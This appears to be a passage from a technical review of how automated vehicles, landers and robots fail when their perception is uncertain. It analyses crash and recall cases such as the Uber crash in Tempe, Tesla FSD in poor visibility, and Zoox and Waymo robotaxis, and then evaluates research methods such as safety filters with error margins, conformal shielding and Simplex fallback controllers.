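SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2's Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) lists the planned changes, including redundant altimeters of different types, a speed sensor that does not depend on lighting, and a larger crater database. The new hardware suggests that the company did not expect software changes alone to be enough. But the next lander's destination was near the equator, where a successful landing would provide little evidence about navigation in polar shadows.

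In his explanation on an earnings call, Altemus did not specify how the software combined the altimeter and camera readings or whether it had any measure of their errors. His account is therefore not enough to determine whether different software could have kept Athena upright with the same readings.

### The Tempe crash

The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, provides much more detail. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its driving system reported no sensor failures during the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

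| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
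| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

This is the same kind of failure as the two-sided obstacle, except that the point estimate was a category instead of a position. There was good reason for uncertainty about what the object was, but much less about which way it was moving. A tracker could have preserved the pedestrian's path across the road by keeping several possible labels, or by keeping her past positions regardless of the label. Uber made the second change after the crash, so the remedy did not require planning with probabilities.

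The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. This triggered a one-second pause that Uber called action suppression, during which the car did not brake for the hazard. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car was designed to brake hard after the pause only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

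The lost tracking history probably mattered more than the pause. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 31 and 35 mph. The car needed about 42 m to stop, and it still had that much room 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software was predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

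Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their growing complacency as contributing factors. The other factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight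 of testing.

These findings are compatible with the software failures in the table. Uber's design relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, but did not alert her when the software first predicted a collision. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, as would a pipeline that had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

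Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. It views the road only through cameras. A separate part of the software, the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of the first four reports, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, with six more recent incidents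 still to be analysed (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. As with a blinded lidar, the software could then show an empty lane whether the road was clear or a car was hidden.

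Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This suggests that some of the failures were avoidable with the same cameras, although affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. Even a perfect warning could only give the driver time to take over or make the car slow down, because it could not restore an image that glare had washed out.

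The design of the detection system is largely undisclosed. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the software logic, the alert thresholds, and the numbers of missed and false detections. It also asked about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, and about a 2024 change that turned one degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (20 October 2026) described the investigation as still active and mentioned no recall resulting from it.

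### Smoke at a fire scene

A vehicle with several kinds of sensors can still fail to recognise degraded visibility. Zoox's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but on 20 June 2026 one drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene that had no cones around it. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with a remote operator's guidance. The vehicle was empty, and Zoox identified no injuries.

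Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company released a software update on 15 July. It said it had experienced only one such event, but left the form's "description of the cause" blank. The smoke may have hidden the scene from the sensors, or the software may have failed to recognise smoke in usable data. The rapid update makes the second explanation more plausible, although an update could also make a car avoid smoke that its sensors cannot see through.

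Fire scenes are also a broader concern for regulators. Campbell (2026) notes in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how automated vehicles respond in emergencies.

### Waymo cars on flooded roads

Waymo's recall of 3,791 robotaxis in spring 2026 involved a hazard that the cars apparently detected. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), it entered the water, Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

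The recall report, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), described software that might allow a car "to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), describing the agency's letter of 11 May, likewise reports that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car.

On this description, the main failure was a poor decision, though there is some doubt because recognising water is easier than estimating its depth. A camera can't see the road under muddy water, and slowing down is a reasonable response to a shallow puddle. The error began in perception if the perception software passed on a single estimate of "shallow", but it was in planning if the output indicated that the water might be deep and the vehicle continued anyway. Waymo has not published enough about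 the design to show which explanation is correct.

In either case, stopping before the water would have been safer than slowing down and entering it, and a car that had already slowed could probably have stopped. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo initially restricted service in bad weather and updated its maps. With these measures, the car faces fewer difficult decisions but does not necessarily make them better. In May the company was still developing a full remedy.

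### Braking for obstacles that aren't there

Despite these cases, automated vehicles should not react to every sign of danger, because they would sometimes brake when there is none. NHTSA's long-running investigation of Tesla's driver assistance concerns this problem. The agency opened it in February 2022 after drivers complained that their cars braked for no apparent reason, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, at highway speed and with nothing ahead in their lane.

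NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 incidents among 695,000 vehicles, after removing duplicates, but no collisions. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard and a steep fall in reports, to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022, though publicity had also influenced how many people complained. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

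Whether unnecessary braking causes a crash depends partly on the vehicle behind. If a car loses 15 mph and the driver behind slows by the same amount 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 10 m. The cars would collide if they started 8 m apart, but not if they started 40 m apart. Zoox reported that motorcycles rear-ended two of its test vehicles within five days in April 2024. Before the first collision, the test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while the motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. NHTSA closed its investigation of Zoox's hard braking after the company issued a recall and updated the software.

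Engineers therefore have to choose how much evidence a car needs before it acts. Suppose its sensors report an unexpected obstacle every 100 miles, and one report in 1,000 is real. Braking for every report would mean 999 unnecessary stops for each useful one, while ignoring them all would mean hitting something every 100,000 miles. If waiting one second for more data eliminates 99% of the false reports, the car makes only about ten unnecessary stops for each useful one, but at 20 m/s it travels 20 m while it waits.

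Uber chose to do nothing during that second, which is the most dangerous way to use it. A car can instead ease off the accelerator, warn its driver or brake gently while it collects more data. These actions do little harm if the detection is false. They are harder to justify when a planner receives only "obstacle" or "no obstacle", with no indication of how uncertain the detection is.

Tesla may have faced the same choice. In its documents on both investigations, NHTSA discussed the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021. The agency noted that some of the unexpected-braking data coincided with that move. In its July letter, it asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility. It also asked whether those changes had caused the system to miss more real hazards, which nobody has established.

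### Sorting the cases

The table separates the apparent cause of each failure from the question of whether other software could have avoided it with the same sensors.

| Case | Apparent cause | Avoidable with the same sensors? | What is known of the internal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Bad reading accepted | Yes, two of the three units were correct | Published in detail |
| Hakuto-R | Good reading rejected | Very likely, the rangefinder was correct | Outline of the filter only |
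| Athena | Bad altimeter readings, unfamiliar camera views | Unknown | Almost nothing |
| Tempe | Good tracking data discarded, then braking suppressed | Yes, the car had room to stop 2.2 seconds before impact | Published in detail |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Degradation unnoticed or noticed too late | Perhaps in some of the nine crashes | Detection logic undisclosed |
| Zoox in smoke | Degradation unnoticed | Probably | Cause left blank in the recall report |
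| Waymo in floods | Poor decision | Probably, by stopping before the water | Undisclosed |
| Tesla's unexpected braking | False readings acted on | Probably, since reports fell after software updates | Undisclosed |

Ignoring uncertainty was only part of the problem in most of these cases. A planner that received a probability for each possible label might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but so might a tracker that kept more of the object's history. On Qantas flight 72, a standard deviation calculated from unit 1's usual accuracy would have made no difference, because the bad values were marked as valid. Hakuto-R's software did check whether its sensor was reliable, but it got the wrong answer because its assumptions about the terrain were wrong.

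The judgments in the avoidability column also rely on hindsight. Naming a rule that would have handled one known accident is easier than showing that the rule would not have caused others. To show that, engineers would have to test it on all the flights and drives that ended safely.

### Missing successes and missing mileage

Accident records are a poor guide to whether software should trust or reject odd sensor readings, because they leave out the times when the chosen rule worked. Suppose a filter saves 99 landings by rejecting faulty readings and loses one by rejecting a correct reading. Investigators would study the one crash, and the filter would look like a mistake. Crash reports also usually leave out software failures that a supervising driver corrects, such as when the driver takes over in fog and avoids a crash.

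The nine Tesla crashes also can't be turned into a useful rate without knowing how far cars drove on FSD in glare, fog and dust. To judge whether the system made driving more dangerous, one would also need human drivers' crash rate in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but this would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. Similarly, the Los Angeles Times's figure of 170 million driverless miles for Waymo is a limited measure of how its cars handle floods, because it does not separate out miles on flooded roads.

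Even the count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Companies generally had to report crashes within one to five days of learning of them, but Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) describes an audit of Tesla reports that arrived at least several months late. According to Mediafax's *Tesla este investigată pentru raportarea cu mari întârzieri a accidentelor*, Tesla blamed a data collection fault, which it said it had fixed. Mediafax adds that the United States has relaxed the reporting rules for minor crashes with driver assistance, and that Tesla accounted for about 86% of reported cases. That percentage depends on how many such cars Tesla has sold and how much data they send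 back, so it does not measure relative danger.

Many of the published reports also omit the details needed to identify a cause. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. In two earlier crashes, in October 2025, trucks hit Teslas that had stopped on highways in Florida and Arizona, and one person died in each. Tesla reported that driver assistance had been active shortly before both impacts, but withheld the crash narratives and software versions. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), possible explanations include unexpected braking, a medical emergency and a driver who fell asleep.

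If unexpected braking stopped those cars, it is more dangerous than the 25,900 incidents without a collision would suggest. NHTSA's closed inquiry can't settle this because it covered only the 2021 and 2022 model years, and both stopped Teslas were 2020 models.

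## Tests of pipelines that account for perception error

A fair test of a more cautious pipeline has to count unfinished tasks as well as collisions, because a robot can avoid collisions by not moving. The test also needs a simple baseline, such as a fixed safety margin, which might work as well as an elaborate uncertainty estimate. The sensor's information limits how well any design can perform, so at best these methods prevent the failures that are avoidable with that information.

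### Safety filters with an error margin

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out. Engineers often build one from a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary of the safe region and negative outside it. To qualify, h must have at least one command in every safe state that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe region, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. The filter replaces the planner's command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

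Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 1 m from a shelf and can change its speed almost instantly. Let h be the distance minus 1 m, and let α(h) be h per second. The filter then limits the approach speed to 4 m/s at a distance of 5 m and to 1 m/s at 2 m, and the robot never gets closer than 1 m. But if the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.8 m, the filter only stops the robot 0.2 m from the shelf, where the sensor reads 1 m.

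Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this kind of error. If the estimated state x̂ is never more than ε from the true state, they require

rate of change of h at x̂ ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + ε (A + B × size of the command)

The constants A and B bound how much the terms of the original inequality can differ between the estimated state x̂ and the true state. If the inequality holds at x̂ by at least this margin, it must also hold at the true state.

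In the shelf example, A is 1 per second and B is zero, so the speed limit becomes the measured distance minus 1 m minus ε. With ε = 0.8 m, the robot may approach at only 0.2 m/s when the sensor reads 2 m. At a reading of 1.5 m it has to back away, even if the reading is correct. B matters when the effect of a command depends on the uncertain state. For example, if a car's estimate of an obstacle's direction is wrong, a sharper turn may bring the car closer to the obstacle, so the margin grows with the size of the command.

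The proof needs a valid error bound for every reading. It also assumes that a single reading is enough to determine the state, which is false when a van may be hiding a pedestrian, because the camera image is the same whether or not anyone is there. Finally, it assumes that the same state always produces the same reading, which is false when the sensor has random noise.

Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. Dean and colleagues note that practical versions often let the filter violate it at a high penalty. This keeps the software running, but the proof does not apply while the inequality is violated.

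### A margin that grows on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers usually estimate ε from test data, but a neural network can make much larger errors on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) therefore make the margin depend on how unfamiliar the input is. Before deployment, they run the perception network on data with known true states and record its error and an uncertainty score for each input. They discard inputs whose scores are far from the average and find the largest remaining ratio of error to score. In operation, the margin is that ratio multiplied by the current input's score. With a ratio of 0.1 m per unit, the margin would be 0.2 m for a familiar scan with a score of 2 and 2 m for an unfamiliar scan with a score of 20.

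The tests covered two scores. One measures the disagreement among several separately trained networks. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and compares how sensitive that network's output is to its parameters on the new input and on the training data.

In one simulation, a small racing car had to use lidar to drive around an obstacle. Its perception network was trained on circular obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 m. All three filters kept the same network when the obstacles changed to squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each filter had 1,000 runs.

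| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

With SCOD, the car avoided every collision and finished more often than it did without a margin. The ensemble was slightly better at recognising unfamiliar scans, but its score rose so steeply that the car usually stopped and never finished.

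Dean and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain SCOD's success. It requires the margin to cover the error every time, but SCOD's margin covered the distance error in only 21% of cases and the heading error in 54%. The zero collisions are an experimental result for these obstacles, and the true collision rate for them could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The filter also received the obstacle's true radius, which a robot wouldn't know for an unfamiliar object.

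The result depended heavily on which calibration data the researchers discarded. When they kept almost all of it, a few inputs with unusually low scores more than doubled the ratio for distance, and the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs instead of 3.9%. An engineer preparing for unknown conditions can't choose the cut-off by testing in those conditions.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera was trained on a sphere in clear scenes and tested on a cube in fog-like light. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with either adaptive margin. But the robot had no goal to reach, since the planner only steered it towards the obstacle, so standing still would have avoided collisions just as well. The main comparisons in both simulations also omit a filter with a large fixed margin, so it is unclear from them how much of the benefit came from adapting the margin.

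### Acting on a set of possible states

Perception software can also output a set of states that probably includes the true one. Conformal prediction is one way to choose how large this set must be.

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a taxiing aircraft is at the left edge, centre or right edge of the taxiway. An engineer tests it on 99 calibration images with known positions, and in 95 of them it gives the true position a probability of at least 10%. If the software then outputs the set of all positions with a probability of at least 10%, that set will contain the true position at least 95% of the time on new images from the same source.

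*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a shield, which lists the actions that are safe enough in each state. The conformal shield allows an action only if it is listed for every state in the set. If crosswinds make it unsafe to go straight at either edge, the lists might look like this.

| Position | Allowed actions |
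|---|---|
| Left edge | Turn right |
| Centre | Turn left, go straight, turn right |
| Right edge | Turn left |

For a new image, the network assigns a probability of 50% to the centre, 45% to the left edge and 5% to the right edge. A deterministic pipeline treats the centre as the true position and may turn left, which would take the aircraft off the taxiway if it is at the left edge. The 95% set contains the centre and the left edge, and the only action on both lists is to turn right. If the engineer wants a 99% guarantee, the threshold might have to fall to 3%. The set then contains all three positions, and the aircraft is stuck because their lists have no action in common.

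The guarantee assumes that new images and positions come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Fog, a different camera or an attacker can break this assumption. The shield can break it too, because it changes where the aircraft goes and therefore what its camera sees. Scarbro and colleagues' initial calibration data come from an aircraft without the shield, so they leave the shield's safety guarantee unproven. They suggest collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating, and repeating the process.

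Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over images. If one image in 20 is foggy, the set could contain the true position in 97% of clear images but only 57% of foggy ones. The guarantee also applies to one image at a time, so over 30 images with independent errors, there is a 79% chance that at least one set misses the true position.

Scarbro and colleagues tested a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, with 15 combinations of position and heading. They measured how often the perception network produced each set, then used a model checker to calculate the probabilities of failing and getting stuck over runs of up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with a shield that trusted a single estimate. It also made the robot more likely to complete its run at the 95% level, but less likely at 99% and 99.5%, because the robot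 often got stuck.

The calculation draws a new perception error at every step, so it leaves out persistent errors, such as those from a dirty lens. Scarbro and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of failure for a shield with perfect perception, but it is very loose. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 10%, the bound over 30 steps is 96%.

### Choosing the riskiest possible state

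Miao and colleagues also tried to prevent the 45 failures in their cruise-control simulations by adding a correction between the camera software and the controller. A second neural network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of camera estimates and true states, generates a set of possible true states that could have produced the current estimate. The correction passes the riskiest of these states to the unchanged controller. If the camera software reports a gap of 30 m and the generated gaps range from 24 to 37 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 24 m.

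This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, so at least those 33 failures were avoidable with the same camera. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

In the other 12 scenarios, the set did not always contain the true state. In a separate test, it contained the true state for 91.2% of the data. The results also depended on the steering controller. Without the correction, each of the three controllers failed in 15 scenarios. The correction prevented failure in all 15 with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third.

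This method works only if an action that is safe for the riskiest state is also safe for every other state in the set. Braking for the shortest possible gap meets this condition. If an obstacle may be on the left or the right, no single state is the riskiest, because swerving away from one possible position takes the robot towards the other. Miao and colleagues also didn't test whether subtracting a fixed distance from every estimate would have worked equally well.

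### Moving to get a better view

A robot can also reduce its uncertainty by moving to where its sensors work better, but a certainty-equivalent planner never chooses a path for that reason. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the effect of position on camera error in the plan.

The software first learns a bound on the error for each position. It then plans a path together with rules for correcting the motion after each reading. It also calculates a tube around the path, containing every state the robot could reach if all errors stayed within their bounds. The whole tube must avoid the obstacles, and the planner penalizes a wide tube. Because poor readings widen the tube, the path shifts towards places with a better view.

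Suppose a robot has to go through a doorway with 0.5 m to spare on each side. If it takes the direct route through a dark room, its position could be off by 0.8 m at the door. On a longer route past a lamp, the error would be at most 0.3 m. A certainty-equivalent planner ignores this error and takes the direct route, while the information-seeking planner takes the longer one because only there is the error smaller than the clearance.

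Leeman and colleagues compared their method with a certainty-equivalent planner and with an information-seeking planner without a safety margin. The table gives the share of 750 simulated runs that violated a constraint.

| System | VISION-SLS | Certainty equivalence | Information seeking without a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in light and dark areas | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car with a partly blocked overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
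| Quadrotor with an onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid without a camera | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |

Certainty equivalence did equally well on two of the four systems. On the humanoid, the error bound was the same everywhere, so moving could not improve the readings and both methods found the same solution. The quadrotor result is less clear. One passage of the paper describes the certainty-equivalent quadrotor hitting obstacles, but the results table and a later passage give it a perfect record. Information seeking without a safety margin did worst on every system, which suggests the margin mattered more than the better view.

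The method guarantees that the car will not violate any constraints as long as the error bound holds, so the 1.6% probably reflects errors outside the bound. In a separate check, the bound held at 99% of sampled states when the researchers calibrated it with 500 images, and at 91.4% with 50. Planning the car's 4.5-second manoeuvre took 3.6 seconds.

All three runs on a real wheeled robot in an office were safe, but this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence.

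### Separating sensor noise from changed dynamics

A robot may respond to uncertainty in a way that doesn't address its cause, such as moving more gently when a sensor reading is wrong, or smoothing the readings when the problem is a heavy object. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate signals to choose the response. When a reading is far from those in normal operation, the software tries to clean it up. When the robot's motion differs from the prediction of a learned dynamics model, the software reduces the commands by 30%.

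The test used a simulated arm that lifts a cube, with 1,000 attempts per condition. The combined response in the table uses the same two signals but applies both remedies whenever either signal is high.

| Response | Normal | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Combined | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Separate | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

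The separate response was clearly better than the combined one under every disturbance. With noisy sensors, the reading signal was high on 85.2% of steps and the dynamics signal on only 1.8%, so the software could usually identify the sensors as the source of the problem.

However, no real robot could clean up its readings as this simulation did. The software took the true state from the simulator, added fresh noise to it five times and averaged the results. With independent noise, this cuts the standard deviation by more than half without any delay. It also removes any error that would have persisted in a real sensor. Kumar and colleagues did this to test the routing separately from any particular noise filter, and they suggest a Kalman or learned filter for a physical robot. The 94.2% and 80.4% are therefore estimates of what the routing could achieve with an unrealistically good remedy.

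The same shortcut may explain why the combined response did slightly worse than no response with the heavier cube. The sensors were accurate in that condition, so "cleaning" a reading replaced it with an average of noisy ones. The combined response fell 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points below the unmodified controller in all four tests of changed mass or friction, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But a real noise filter might not reduce performance in the same way.

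### Detecting situations the robot has not learned

Adaptive margins and separate responses depend on scores that rise when something is wrong. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The scores measure how far the model's internal representation of a situation is from its representations of the training demonstrations. Computing them requires only one model and took as little as a fiftieth of the time needed to measure the disagreement between two models.

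They first tested whether the scores were higher on tasks where the model often failed. The correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for the better of their two scores and 0.75 for the two-model ensemble, but counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. The test mainly measures how well a score reflects the amount of training the model had on each task, and it gives little evidence about whether the score can predict failure on a particular attempt.

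Within a single task, the scores were much less useful. Keller and colleagues evaluated each score by the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the best score, this probability was 0.61. It was low partly because the same starting situation led to success in some runs and failure in others, so no score calculated before the attempt could have predicted every outcome.

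They then changed the inputs deliberately. The table shows the probability that a changed input scores higher than an unchanged one.

| Change | Score from features of the inputs | Score from features of the planned action | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly reworded instruction | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Wrist camera black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mild noise in both images | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
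| Reported arm position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Failing to detect the image noise did no harm, because the noise didn't noticeably reduce the model's success. The position offset is more worrying, because averaging can't remove it. A score based only on the arm's reported state detected the offset every time, but the offset had little effect on the scores that also covered images and instructions. Separate scores for each input might therefore help a robot find a faulty sensor. However, the arm may start each task in nearly the same position, which would make an offset easy to detect.

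A warning is useful only if the robot can respond with a better action. Keller and colleagues tested this by handing the most uncertain situations to a second model, which had trained on similar changes. When the wrist camera's image was black, the second model succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original model in none. When something hid the target object, the second model's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's. All tests were in simulation with one type of model, and the second model always started from the beginning of the task instead of taking over midway.

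### When an uncertainty estimate improves the decision

Even an accurate uncertainty estimate has no effect if later stages use it badly. Deglurkar and colleagues measure its value by the system's final output. They write the probability of a bad outcome as a sum over all types of scene z and all values of l, which describes how the stated uncertainty relates to the actual error:

P(bad outcome) = Σ P(bad outcome | l, z) × P(l | z) × P(z)

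Engineers can run the pipeline's later stages on recorded data to measure how much harm a poor uncertainty estimate does in each type of scene, and then work out how accurate the estimate has to be.

One test system warns pilots during landing if a vehicle is on the runway. A detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and a tracker combines the scores from successive images into a probability that the vehicle exists. The simplest tracker divides each score by one minus the score and multiplies the results to get the odds that the vehicle is real. Three scores of 0.9 give odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If only 60% of detections with that score are correct, the odds should be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, even if the errors are independent.

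On data from 12 landing scenarios, this tracker was the most sensitive to badly calibrated scores. Two others, which used the average and variance of recent scores, were much less sensitive. Suppose a detector's scores are badly calibrated for 20% of objects. A tracker that goes wrong on half of those objects and 5% of the rest has an overall error rate of 14%. If it went wrong on only 15% of those objects and still 5% of the rest, its overall error rate would be 7%.

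In tests on recorded driving, using the uncertainty estimate involved a trade-off. One planner kept further from another car when the prediction of that car's path was less certain. This made driving safer but worse overall, partly because the planner's own car strayed from its lane. Another planner responded to uncertainty by staying in the centre of the lane. It did best at medium uncertainty, because at high uncertainty it gave too little weight to the other car.

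Xu and colleagues pass uncertainty through a whole pipeline, from tracking to control. In simulated encounters at a junction, their vehicle had no collisions. The collision rate was 36% with a deterministic planner and 10% with a planner that limited the probability of a collision within its own optimisation. Xu and colleagues' pipeline instead calculates that probability before planning. If it is above 1%, the software marks off a rectangle of road that excludes the other vehicle's predicted path, and the planner only has to find a route within that rectangle. This avoids cases where high uncertainty leaves a planner with no solution. A full cycle takes 12.7 milliseconds.

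The pipeline still reduces part of the belief to a single answer, because it excludes only the path for the other driver's most likely action. If the other driver has a 50% chance of turning away and a 45% chance of crossing the junction, the close probabilities raise the overall uncertainty and make the vehicle more cautious, but the excluded area still covers only the path of the turn. The vehicle could therefore remain in the way of a driver who crosses. The tests also included small wheeled robots, but the comparison of collision rates comes from simulation.

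### Simplex and other fallback controllers

Designs that account for uncertainty can still be repeatable. Once engineers have fixed the networks and thresholds, a safety filter or conformal shield always treats the same image the same way. Miao and colleagues' correction draws random samples, but a fixed seed would make it repeatable too.

In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, engineers have to verify only a simple backup controller and a monitor, not the complex controller that normally drives the robot. Before the robot carries out each command, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe afterward. If not, the monitor blocks the command and switches control to the backup.

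In the braking example, the simple controller could apply the brakes fully. At 20 m/s, the car needs 28.6 m to stop and travels another metre in each 50-millisecond cycle, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the gap is still at least 29.6 m. This protects the car from any mistake by the complex controller, but the monitor's estimate of the gap may be wrong. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 m and the engineers accept a 1% risk of switching too late, the monitor has to switch at about 41 m.

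If both controllers rely on the same camera, an error that hides an obstacle from one controller also hides it from the monitor. A fallback with its own sensors gives better protection. Volvo's emergency braking system could have served as an independent fallback in the Tempe crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The fallback also needs a safe action and enough time to carry it out. Yun and Azizan point out that switching to a fallback after detecting an unfamiliar input can come too late. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft must keep flying, so its fallback needs a usable estimate of speed and attitude even when the main sensors have failed.
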